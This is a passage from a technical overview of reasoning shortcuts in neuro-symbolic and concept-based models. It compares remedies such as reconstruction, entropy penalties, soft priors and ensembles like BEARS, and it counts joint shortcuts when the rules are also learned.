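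Without labelled anchors, an earlier version of soft grounding recognised 27% of the digits on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 96% for Soft-PNet. When the task was to judge whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board is valid, the figures were 32% and 99%. Renaming the four digits never changes whether a board is valid, so 4! = 24 mappings from images to digits fit even complete data, and labelled digits are needed to identify the correct one.

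Soft-PNet's advantage over Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method is less certain. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the Soft-PNet paper reports 85% digit accuracy for the older method with the Semantic Loss, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98%. The two methods performed about equally well on the other two tasks. Soft-PNet was faster, taking 21.5 seconds per pass through the Sudoku data, compared with 43.4 for the older method.

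The paper calls the anchors its most important component because removing them from the Sudoku system reduced the F₁ score for boards from 88 to 32. But it also reports a larger drop, to 3, when the system keeps only one candidate per board. One candidate is a poor estimate of the average, and the system can end up training on its own early mistakes.

### Losses that penalise merging

A *reconstruction loss* requires no concept labels. A second network, the decoder, learns to redraw the input from the predicted concepts and extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting.

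In the toy digit task, 60 readings fit 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One of them reads both 2 and 5 as 4. A 4 then doesn't determine which of the two digits the decoder should draw, so this reading has a high reconstruction loss. Another reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. The decoder can learn to draw a 2 when it receives a 4, a 3 when it receives a 1, and so on, and the reconstruction is perfect. The loss excludes the 24 readings that give two digits the same value and leaves 36, of which 35 are wrong.

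This works only if the decoder draws each digit from that digit's own concept. The 2023 theorem requires different *combinations* to have different concept vectors, and the collapse above meets this requirement. It maps (4, 5) to (5, 4) and (3, 2) to (1, 4), so a decoder that sees both concepts can use the first to tell whether the second image shows a 5 or a 2. All 60 readings meet this weaker requirement, because pairs with different sums always get different vectors.

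For the driving rule, perfect reconstruction would exclude the 21 maps that merge combinations and leave the five that rearrange them, including the swap of pedestrians and red lights. Reconstructing a street scene is also hard, and Marconato and colleagues note that it would take extra information, such as outlines of the objects.

*Contrastive learning* serves the same purpose without a decoder. It trains the network to assign the same concepts to two altered copies of an image, such as a digit shifted by a few pixels, and different concepts to different images. This also discourages collapses and permits renamings, but it has no formal guarantee. The alterations must preserve the concept, so turning a 6 upside down is unsuitable because it then looks like a 9. If the loss treats every other image in a training batch as different, it also pushes two images of a 4 toward different concepts.

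Excluding collapses is still useful if some concept labels are available. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it would leave only one wrong concept mapping, which a single labelled digit would rule out.

### Entropy maximisation

The cheapest remedy is a penalty on using some concept values more often than others. For k concepts, the version in the 2023 experiments is

1 − (1/k) Σᵢ H(p(cᵢ))

Here p(cᵢ) is the network's average prediction for concept i over many images, and H is its entropy, scaled so that the maximum is 1. If a digit reader uses only three of the ten values, equally often, H is log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 and the penalty is 0.52. If it uses all ten equally often, the penalty is zero, even if it assigns the wrong digits to the images.

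According to the overview, there is no known proof that this entropy penalty reduces the number of shortcuts. The penalty can also favour the wrong map when some concepts are more common than others. Suppose 1% of images show a pedestrian and half show a red light, independently of each other. The correct concepts have entropies of 0.08 and 1, so the penalty is 0.46. A network that predicts both a pedestrian and a red light whenever the car has to stop predicts each concept on about half of the images, so its penalty is almost zero, and it still gets every task label right.

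In practice, the penalty can help anyway. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and its action score from 71.4 to 72.1 without any annotation, but the concepts still collapsed completely for some actions.

### Smoothing

*Smoothing* prevents the network from being very confident about any single image. Entropy maximisation allows such confidence, since a network can be certain about each image and still use all values equally often. Yang and colleagues proved an upper limit on shortcut risk for smoothed networks, but this limit does not single out the right concepts.

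Smoothing excludes all deterministic shortcuts because each gives some concept vector a probability of one, but it also excludes the intended map for the same reason. Mixed shortcuts remain possible. For example, an extractor that splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" never gives either more than 0.5, and "stop" still has a probability of one.

If the network predicts its concepts independently, smoothing can reward a mistake. Suppose it keeps every concept probability between 0.1 and 0.9. For a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, the network's most accurate allowed prediction is 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "red light", which gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.91. If it assigns 0.9 to both, "stop" gets 1 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.99. Training on the task label would therefore favour predicting a red light that isn't there.

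The overview lists smoothing as untested against shortcuts on arithmetic, visual logic and driving alike.

### Choosing the target in abductive learning

In abductive learning, a distance function determines which of the allowed concept vectors becomes the training target. Suppose two digits, 4 and 5, are labelled with their sum, 9, and the network reads them as 3 and 5. If the distance is the number of changed digits, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 are equally close, and choosing 3 + 6 would reinforce the misreading of the 4.

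Yang and colleagues proved that setting the distance between all vectors to zero lowers the risk of shortcuts compared with other approaches. The network's current guess then no longer influences which target the module chooses. This can help in digit addition if the module picks at random among the digit pairs that add up to the given sum. An image of a 0 appears with sums from 0 to 9. The value 0 is possible for all of these sums, but 9 is possible only when the sum is 9, so the correct value turns up most often among the targets.

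In the driving task, "stop" always allows the same three concept vectors. Choosing among them at random makes each one the target a third of the time for every "stop" image, so the network learns nothing about which concept is present. Marconato and colleagues point out that no choice of distance guarantees that the module recovers the true concepts.

### Encoding the rules as a matrix

Takemura and Inoue try to reduce shortcuts by changing how the system applies its rules. They write each rule as a row of a matrix, with one column for each basic statement, such as "the images show a 2 and a 3", and another for its negation. They multiply this matrix by the network's outputs to measure how far the outputs violate each rule, and train the network to reduce the violation.

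They tested the method on MNIST-Half, adding up to three sums to the original four. The table shows digit accuracy in percent for their method and for two versions of NeurASP, which uses an answer set solver:

| Added sums | Maps that fit the sums | Matrix method | NeurASP, digit pairs listed | NeurASP, arithmetic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 |
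| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The sum 0 + 2 = 2 already determines every digit. The further sums rule out nothing more, but the matrix method reached high accuracy only with them. DeepProbLog, which had failed to fit even the original sums, stayed at 0.2% throughout.

The matrix rules also contain more information than the rule of addition. For a sum of 5, the published example requires the images to be a 2 and a 3, in that order, whereas addition would also allow 1 + 4. Taken literally, these rules allow only the intended reading, even for the original four sums. However, the 41.1% in the first row is what a collapse would give, which suggests that training did not satisfy the rules or that the experiment used a looser version.

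The method did better in the earlier experiment, in which the network had to learn the digit 6 from a rule about upside-down images. The network recognised 92% of the 6s, and 66% of the 9s when the researchers hid those instead. The encoding changed which solution training found, but the trivial way of satisfying the rule was still available.

### Soft priors

A developer may know facts that usually hold, such as that a red and a green light are rarely on together. Song and Hoehndorf add such facts as a *soft prior*. Each violation multiplies the weight of a concept vector by e^(−βλ), where λ is the weight of the fact and β sets the strength of the whole prior. At βλ = 1, a vector with both lights on keeps 37% of its weight. Training maximises

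log Z_y − log Z_all

where Z_all is the total weighted probability of all concept vectors and Z_y is the part that leads to the correct label.

A soft prior can still work when some of its facts are wrong. If errors in the facts change the total penalty on any concept vector by at most ε, the vector's log-probability under the prior changes by at most 2βε. A hard constraint removes vectors, so one wrong constraint can rule out the correct one. Song and Hoehndorf tested both versions on a task with three binary digits, using constraints that do not hold for all the data. The hard version scored 52 on the concepts and the soft version scored 78. A wrong fact that favours a shortcut can still push the soft version towards it.

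The prior does not exclude any map that fits the labels. Song and Hoehndorf show that its influence on training vanishes once the network puts all its probability on one vector per image. It vanishes earlier, once the network has learned the task, because Z_y equals Z_all as soon as all the probability is on vectors with the correct label, however the network divides it among them.

They tested whether this is enough by training digit addition from ten random starting points. The sum doesn't determine the order of the two digits, so they gave the system a prior about the order that matched how they had constructed the data. In nine of the ten runs, the system came close to the true concept mapping, defined as an F₁ score above 0.85. DeepProbLog and three other methods did not reach that score in any run.

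The nine successes refer to the concepts after a decoding step, which selects the most probable concept vector using the predicted sum and the prior. The network's own predictions, which another task would use if it reused the network without the decoder, averaged only 50, compared with 21 for DeepProbLog. The network's score fell to 26 without the information about order, so the improvement came from that one fact. On the six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the prior raised the concept score from 31 to 36, still well below the score with full concept labels.

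### Concept labels from pretrained models

Developers can also ask a large vision-language model to label the concepts. Marconato and colleagues expect such models to have learned elementary concepts, such as colour and shape, from the huge numbers of captioned images they were trained on. But the same researchers cite work by Debole and colleagues, among others, showing that these models can fail to recognise some basic visual concepts.

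When a concept is rare, a labelling model can have a low error rate and still be wrong most of the times it reports that concept. Suppose 1% of the frames show a pedestrian, and the model finds all of them but also reports a pedestrian in 2% of the other frames. It labels about 98% of the frames correctly, yet two thirds of its "pedestrian" labels are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many images, but if the model consistently misses pedestrians behind parked cars, the network learns to miss them as well. It may be safer to have people check a small number of these labels and use the checked images as prototypes.

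### Costs and conflicts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and together. The concept labels in this experiment covered only the digits 4 and 9. The table shows concept F₁ scores in percent:

| Added to the task labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
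| entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| reconstruction, entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| reconstruction, concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| entropy, concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, the concept labels should have been enough, because reading 4 correctly determines how all the even digits are read, and reading 9 correctly does the same for the odd digits. But DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks misread the two labelled digits as well, since they scored below the roughly 20 that recognising those two alone would have given. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the training settings by the label score, which doesn't measure how well a model fits the concept labels.

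Reconstruction also helped less than the theory predicts. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the test, the networks with a reconstruction loss still used only about three digits. The theorem assumes that the style variables contain no information about the digit. If they do contain some, the decoder can draw the right digit from them without using the concept.

Combining entropy with concept labels worked for two of the three systems, but it required a label on every 4 and 9 in thousands of training pairs. Prototypes achieved similar scores with only ten labelled images, and also worked for the Semantic Loss. When images of the same concept look alike, prototypes are the effective option that needs the fewest labels. For driving scenes, labelling many frames has worked better so far, and the system's uncertainty can help to choose which frames to label.

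Some remedies work against each other. Training on concept labels pushes a network's predictions towards certainty, but smoothing caps their confidence. If the cap is 0.9, the loss on each labelled concept can't fall below −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction, because an uncertain prediction doesn't specify which digit the decoder should draw. Entropy maximisation conflicts with labels for rare concepts such as pedestrians, because it pushes the network to predict them far more often than they occur. Each added loss also has a weight that developers must tune.

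## When the system also learns its rules

Most of the results so far assume that a developer has written the correct rules. Concept bottleneck models usually have no such rules, so training also sets the weights of the layer that computes the label from the concepts. Some neuro-symbolic systems learn their rules too, such as Deep Symbolic Learning, which fills in its own table of labels.

A system of this kind fits the labels if

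β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support,

as before, but now training can change β as well as α. Under the fixed driving rule, the network could only turn a "stop" combination into another "stop" combination. With a learned rule, it can turn it into any combination, provided it never gives a "stop" and a "go" combination the same output. The rule then adapts to whatever the network reports, so errors in the two parts can cancel out.

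### A wrong rule for odd sums

In their 2025 paper on concept-based models, Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the label is 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. Suppose the network reads every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, and the system learns to subtract the second value from the first:

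| Example | Network's reading | Learned rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 7 (never in training) | 0 and 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The system gets most digits wrong and uses the wrong operation, but it fits all the training labels. It fails when the even digit comes first.

If a developer had fixed the correct rule, the network could still have learned to misread the digits in the same way, because 0 and 1 have the same parity as the digits they replace. But the system would then have labeled 2 and 7 correctly, since 0 + 1 is odd, as is 2 + 7.

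A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair of learned concepts and learned rules that fits the training labels perfectly but differs from the intended pair in more than the names of the concepts. The concepts, the rules, or both can be wrong.

### When a different name is harmless

With fixed rules, every renaming counts as a shortcut, but a system that learns its rules can adapt them to the new names. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a system has the *intended semantics* if

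α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ relabels the values of each concept separately without merging any of them. The learned rule undoes both changes and then applies the true rule. Substituting the first equation into the second gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination, including those missing from the training data.

In the driving task, suppose the first output is 1 when there is no red light and the second is 1 when there is a pedestrian. The rule "stop if the first output is 0 or the second is 1" is then correct. An engineer who finds out what the outputs mean can rename them and recover the original rule.

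One of the trained concept bottleneck models shows the same thing for digit addition. It assigned the concept "0" to a 4 and "1" to a 3, and its learned table gave 7 as the label for "0" and "1". Once the concepts were renamed to match the digits, the table was ordinary addition. Someone who knew the task was addition could have worked out the names from the table, because the entry for "0" and "0" was 8, which is 4 + 4.

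The definition requires more than a one-to-one map. Suppose a network reports red lights correctly, but its other output is on when there is a pedestrian or a red light but not both. Each of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light still has its own pair of outputs, and "stop if either output is on" is still correct. But renaming the second output cannot make it mean "pedestrian present". If an engineer calls it that and reuses it in the autonomous ambulance, the ambulance will miss a pedestrian crossing at a red light.

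### Matching concepts to names after training

Developers of systems that learn their rules sometimes name the concepts after training. They run the network on annotated images, measure how strongly each learned value correlates with each true value, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm is the standard method for finding this pairing.

If the system has the intended semantics, a few annotated examples are enough to recover the concepts exactly. For example, if a network always outputs "8" for a 4, the first labelled 4 exposes the mismatch. Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that a network is unlikely to learn the intended semantics by chance.

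Renaming the outputs cannot repair a collapse, such as when a network reads every digit as 0 or 1 in the odd-sum task. The best pairing names the two outputs after one even and one odd digit. The network then recognises those two digits every time, but only about one in five of its predictions of each is correct. Those two digits each have an F₁ score of 0.33 and the other eight score 0, so the average is 0.07. A trained Deep Symbolic Learning system also scored 0.07 on this task after matching. Its collapse score was 0.80, which corresponds to using two of the ten possible values.

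### How much larger the count becomes

To count deterministic joint shortcuts, Bortolotti and colleagues sum over pairs of maps and rules:

Σ_(α,β) 1[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support] − C

C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. If the rule is fixed, C = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

We can count the joint shortcuts for the driving rule with two concepts, assuming complete data and a network that can learn any map. The network can send "neither" to any of the four outputs and each of the three "stop" combinations to any of the remaining three, which gives 4 · 3³ = 108 maps that fit the labels with a suitable rule. If a map leaves some outputs unused, the rule can assign any label to those, so there are 216 pairs of map and rule. Eight of these have the intended semantics, because the concepts can be ordered in two ways and the values of each can be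 named in two ways. That leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 under the fixed rule.

The gap widens quickly for the odd-sum task. The counts below assume complete data, one shared reader for both digits, and that the two positions may trade places:

| Number of different digits | Fixed rule | Learned rule | Learned rule, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
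| 5 | 359 | about 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1,480 |
| 8 | 262,143 | about 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 4,354,000 |

We calculated these counts by hand, and the published estimates for learned rules are within about 6% of them. A reader fits the labels if it never gives an even and an odd digit the same value. With eight digits, a reader that outputs only two values uses four of the 64 entries in the rule table, and the other 60 can be filled in 2⁶⁰ ways. These unused entries account for most of the huge counts in the third column, but they have no effect as long as the network never outputs the other values. The last column is a fairer measure of the added ambiguity, and with eight digits it is still about 17 times the count for the fixed rule.

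The identifiability theorem also holds when the system learns its rules. If the three assumptions about the data hold, the inference layer satisfies extremality, and there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, then every system that reaches the maximum score has the intended semantics. The proof adds a step showing that the learned rule must give definite labels, because the maximum score requires the correct label to have a probability of one. The rest of the proof holds that rule fixed and repeats the argument for fixed rules.

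But a count of zero is harder to achieve, because a system that can learn any table needs every combination to occur in training. When one is missing, a system with perfect concepts can put any label in that entry and still fit the data. For example, four well-chosen sums were enough to identify the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 when the rule was fixed, but they give a system that learns its table no information about 4 + 2.

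Addition with all 100 pairs and a shared reader does pass the test. If the reader gave two different digits the same value, the system would have to predict the same label when either was paired with a given third digit, but the correct sums differ. The reader must therefore give each of the ten digits a different value, and the data then determine every entry in the table.

### What the trained systems learned

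Bortolotti and colleagues compared systems with learned rules to DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules. None had concept labels, and all except those for BDD-OIA processed each object separately. The table shows average F₁ scores over five runs, in percent, after matching concepts to names. For the last column, the researchers fed the true concepts into the learned rule and checked the labels it produced:

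| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | given |
| | concept bottleneck model | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Odd or even sum | DeepProbLog | 99 | 43 | given |
| | concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| CLEVR scenes, three classes | DeepProbLog | 99 | 25 | given |
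| | concept bottleneck model | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 69 | 44 | given |
| | concept bottleneck model | 62 | 43 | 42 |

On ordinary addition, which has no joint shortcuts, both kinds of learner found the digits and the rule. On odd sums, the learned rules did about as well as guessing when given the true digits. We would expect this from a table in which training has filled in only a few entries.

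However, the result for addition depended on a small entropy penalty added to the concept bottleneck model's loss. Without it, the label score stayed at 98, but the concept score fell to 74 and the rule score to 37. Concept bottleneck models do not satisfy extremality in general, so the theorem does not guarantee good concepts for them even when the count is zero.

### Accurate concepts with wrong rules

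Full concept labels, which rule out every shortcut on the training data when the rules are fixed, may still leave a learned rule wrong. The researchers tested this on odd sums, again leaving out pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. Some systems also received *rule labels*, meaning that training fed the true digits directly into the rule and corrected its answer. These are the F₁ scores for the task labels, in percent:

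| Concept labels | Rule labels | Kinds of pairs seen in training | Even digit before odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99 | 1 |
| none | all | 99 | 1 |
| all | none | 97 | 40 |
| all | all | 97 | 97 |

A score of 1 is much worse than guessing, probably because the sum is always even in the training data when the left digit is even. A system that learns this pattern gets every missing pair wrong.

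Concept labels raised the score to only 40. This model has a separate weight for each ordered pair of digits, so what it learns about 7 and 2 does not carry over to 2 and 7. It can recognise both digits and still have no basis for predicting the label. A developer who knows that the order of the digits does not matter could build this into the rule layer, so that the label for 7 and 2 also determines the label for 2 and 7.

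Rule labels solved the problem only when combined with concept labels. The rule labels probably covered the missing pairs, because labels for the other pairs would have added nothing once the concepts were accurate. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even this system did not learn the intended rule, since its rule score on the missing pairs averaged only 69, with a standard deviation of 27. That is hard to reconcile with a label score of 97, and the rules may have been better than the rule score suggests. All 25 missing pairs have odd sums, so if they averaged the rule score over both labels, a single wrong entry would have cut it to about half.

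One reason concept labels are not enough is that the training data may lack some combinations of concepts, which is common when concepts are correlated. Suppose a driving system recognizes pedestrians and zebra crossings accurately, but in its training data every pedestrian is on a crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it. The rule "stop at a crossing" then fits the data as well as "stop for a pedestrian". If the system learns the crossing rule, the car won't stop for somebody who crosses elsewhere.

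### Which remedies still work

Processing each object separately is at least as important when the rule is learned as when it is fixed. With a fixed rule, only the intended map fits the label 2C₁ + C₂. With a learned rule and a network that can learn any map, all 24 one-to-one maps fit, but only eight have the intended semantics. Requiring each output to depend only on its own bit rules out the other 16.

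The same example shows that adding more tasks in multi-task learning can force the network to keep all combinations distinct, but cannot force it to store each concept in its own output if the system learns every rule itself. This also applies to adding a reconstruction loss.

In the experiments on odd sums with complete data, concept labels improved both the concepts and the rules. Adding entropy maximisation, reconstruction or contrastive learning improved neither, even when the researchers combined all three. Contrastive learning reduced collapse, however, so it is useful as a step before matching concepts to names. Rule labels alone also failed, as expected, because this task has shortcuts even under the correct rule. On the CLEVR scenes, the researchers could label at most 500 of the many possible combinations, and the learned rules did not generalise to the others.

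Marconato and colleagues say it is unknown whether stronger remedies exist for joint shortcuts. One candidate is a penalty that favours sparse rules. According to the 2025 paper, Goyal and colleagues proved that a variant of the concept bottleneck model with such a penalty recovers the intended concepts. Under fixed rules, error bounds link label risk to concept risk, but no one has yet derived similar bounds for joint shortcuts.

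### Symbols from a prompted model

A large pretrained model can either extract the concepts from the input or write the system's rules.

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) studied the first option in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared networks trained through a fixed program, mainly with a system called Scallop, to pretrained models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash that received only a prompt and passed their answers to the program. Training was more accurate on two digit tasks and on identifying plants from leaves, while prompting was more accurate on CLEVR scenes and on inferring family relationships from a text.

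The researchers then looked at the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted model did not. Scallop had found the true symbols in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for leaves. They call this *symbol hallucination*, which means that the trained network reports symbols that do not appear to be in the input but lead to the right answer. In one text, it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, because the program could not derive the answer from the true facts. Most human judges also disagreed with its descriptions of the edges and shapes of leaves. (The 2026 overview attributes symbol hallucination to prompted language models, but Stein and colleagues define it for the trained network.)

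The selected questions are the ones the prompted model failed on, so they include many ambiguous images and many cases the program handles badly. These percentages therefore do not measure how often hallucination occurs overall.

When the program is correct, a hallucinated symbol that gives the right answer is an ordinary reasoning shortcut, and the theory for fixed rules applies. If the program is wrong, the true concepts do not fit the labels, so training pushes the network away from them. The theorems do not apply in this case because they assume correct rules. Nor do they cover the prompted model, which was not trained on the task's labels. That model can misread a leaf, but the program does not push it toward the error.

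### Rules written by a language model

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the second option in *Auto-formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They gave language models a plain-English description of a task and a list of all its variables with their meanings, and asked for a logical formula. They then built the formula into a neuro-symbolic system and compared that system with one that used an expert's formula.

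The best of the three models tested this way, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were logically equivalent to the expert's. The two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks. Predictions made with gpt-oss-120b's formulas had an F₁ score about three points lower on average than those made with the experts' formulas. The rules cannot explain all of this difference, because on one visual logic task the score was nine points lower even though the two formulas were equivalent.

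The theory for fixed rules still applies if the learned formula is equivalent to the correct one, because the same concept maps fit regardless of who wrote the formula. If a language model correctly writes "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", the 27 maps from before still fit. An incorrect formula can be worse than an ambiguous one because it can exclude the intended concepts, and training cannot then recover them. For another visual task, the smallest model produced a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations.

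The researchers supplied the variables in the experiment, which avoided the question of what the symbols mean, and they leave automatic symbol extraction to future work. A language model that also chose the concepts might pick too few, or divide the scene differently from the person who later uses the system. The counting results and theorems assume that the learned and true concepts have the same possible values. Marconato and colleagues describe the case where these values differ as unexplored, and expect it to allow more shortcuts.

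## Showing which concepts are undetermined

Sometimes a developer cannot pay for concept labels or find the extra rules that would remove the last shortcut. The system is then more useful if it is uncertain about the concepts that the labels leave undetermined and confident about the rest. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, call such a system *aware* of its shortcuts. They also require it to keep its label accuracy and avoid expensive annotation. For example, an autonomous ambulance that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0 can slow down or hand control to a person.

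### A mixture of the fitting maps

An aware system is a weighted mixture of concept remappings that fit the labels, like the mixed shortcuts described earlier. If the map α has the weight ω_α, and the weights add up to one, the probability of the concept vector c for a true combination g is

p(c | g) = Σ_α ω_α · 1[α(g) = c]

Every map in the mixture sends g to a vector with the correct label, so this label has probability one whatever the weights are.

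Suppose a driving network can learn only two maps, the intended one and one that swaps pedestrians and red lights, and each has a weight of one half. A scene with only a pedestrian then has a probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian only" and 0.5 for "red light only", and so does a scene with only a red light. Predictions for scenes with neither or both are certain because the two maps agree on them.

The entropy of p(c | g) measures this uncertainty. It is zero if all the maps in the mixture agree on g, and it can reach log n if they send g to n different vectors. In MNIST-Half, three maps fit the training sums. If they have equal weights, images of a 2, a 3 or a 4 have an entropy of log 3, and images of a 0 or a 1 have an entropy of zero.

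An output value can be unreliable even when images of that digit are not ambiguous. One of the three readings turns a 3 into a 1, so the mixture gives "1" a probability of one third for images of a 3. The value 0 is the only one that never appears for the wrong digit. Marconato and colleagues measure uncertainty by output value, so they describe 0 as the only digit without shortcuts.

One example used to illustrate awareness is a car that is unsure about pedestrians and red lights but sure about green lights. However, the simple driving rule does not depend on green lights, so a fully aware system would be unsure about those too.

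### Why independent predictions cannot express the mixture

DeepProbLog and most similar systems make the independence assumption. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption usually makes awareness impossible. Its example is XOR on images of the digits 0 and 1, with one reader shared by both images. Two maps fit the labels, the intended one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

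If the images show a 1 and a 0, an aware system should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Each digit is then a 1 with probability 0.5. But if the system predicts the digits independently, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both pairs lead to the wrong label, so the correct label has a probability of only 0.5.

Other probabilities do not help. If the two digits are 1 with probabilities a and b, the probability of the wrong label is

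ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is zero only if one of the probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. An independent system that fits the labels must therefore assign probability 1 to one of the two readings.

The general result is about the shape of the set of vectors that can share the probability. An independent system can only use a block, in which some concepts have fixed values and the others take every possible combination of values. Van Krieken and colleagues prove two theorems for yes-or-no concepts, assuming one true concept vector per input and one label per concept vector:

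- If an independent system can represent some mixture that gives every map in a set a positive weight, the vectors to which these maps send each training combination must form a block, and every vector in the block must have the correct label.
- It can represent every weighting of the maps if and only if each training combination has either one possible reading or two that differ in a single concept.

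The theorems assume the network can compute any function of the image, so a larger network would not help. In the driving task, the three vectors that lead to "stop" do not form a block, because the number of vectors in a block of yes-or-no concepts is always a power of two. The system can therefore be uncertain about a pedestrian only if it predicts a red light with certainty, or the reverse. It can still be uncertain about green lights.

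Assuming that concepts are independent can cause problems even without shortcuts. If glare hides which lamp of a traffic light is on, the right belief may be half "red, not green" and half "green, not red". A model that treats red and green as independent cannot represent this belief.

### More flexible networks still need the right loss

In 20 training runs on the XOR task, every independent network learned to predict the labels, but 11 swapped the digits. Faronius and Dos Martires had argued in the same year that independence is not a problem in practice, but their task has no shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues reply. Its label is 0 only if both digits are 1, which is enough to identify the digits if the same network reads both images.

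They compared three kinds of network on both tasks. One predicts the digits independently, one has an output for each of the four digit pairs, and one conditions its prediction of the second digit on its prediction of the first. They trained each network either on the usual label probability or with a *uniform loss*, which encourages equal probabilities on all concept vectors that the label allows.

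The table also gives the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps. A network that is always certain but right 45% of the time has an error of 55. All the networks in the table predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly. The independent network did not learn either task with the uniform loss, so the table leaves that combination out:

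| Network | Loss | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: calibration error | No shortcuts: concept accuracy | No shortcuts: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | label | 45 | 55 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| one output per pair | label | 54 | 45 | 69 | 30 |
| one output per pair | uniform | 46 | 7 | 76 | 1 |
| one digit after the other | label | 45 | 55 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| one digit after the other | uniform | 51 | 10 | 89 | 15 |

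A network that can express the mixture doesn't learn it from the label probability alone, because committing to one reading gives the same score. The uniform loss produces awareness on XOR, but it also adds unwarranted uncertainty in the task without shortcuts. There, the label 1 allows three digit pairs, and the loss pushes the network to give each a probability of one third, even though other training examples determine which pair is right. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed sequential network can handle both tasks, but it needed a different loss for each.

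### An ensemble trained to disagree

BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, trains several concept extractors one after another and averages their concept probabilities. Each extractor can treat the concepts as independent of one another, because an average of independent distributions need not be independent. On XOR, if one extractor assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and another assigns probability 1 to (0, 1), their average gives each pair probability 1/2, which neither extractor can represent alone.

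The t-th member learns by maximising

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL( p_t(c | x) ‖ (1/t) · Σ_{j≤t} p_j(c | x) ) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x))

The first term keeps the labels correct. The second, a KL term between 0 and log t, rewards the new member for differing from the ensemble's average. The third rewards it for spreading its own probability. Suppose the first member classifies a lone pedestrian as a red light. A second member that does the same gets a KL term of 0, while one that classifies the pedestrian correctly gets log 2, or about 0.69. On a "go" image, any disagreement would lower the probability of the label, so the first term favors agreement.

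If the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are too small, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, some members no longer fit the labels. In theory, the ensemble may need as many members as there are maps that fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues used five for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. Training the fifth member on MNIST-Half took almost seven times as long per batch as training an ordinary DeepProbLog system, partly because the loss uses the predictions of the earlier members.

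### Revealing concepts one at a time

A single network can also express the mixture if it predicts the concepts in several steps. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting masked diffusion, a technique for generating text and other discrete data. All concepts start out hidden. At each step, the network takes the image and the concepts revealed so far as input, predicts the hidden ones independently of one another, and reveals some of them. It repeats this until none are hidden.

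On XOR, the network could first sample the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the next step, it receives that digit as input and can give the second digit the opposite value with probability one. The network then produces (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often and never produces the other two pairs, although each step treats the hidden concepts as independent.

Training has no true concepts to hide, so the network first samples a concept vector that leads to the correct label. The loss then has three parts:

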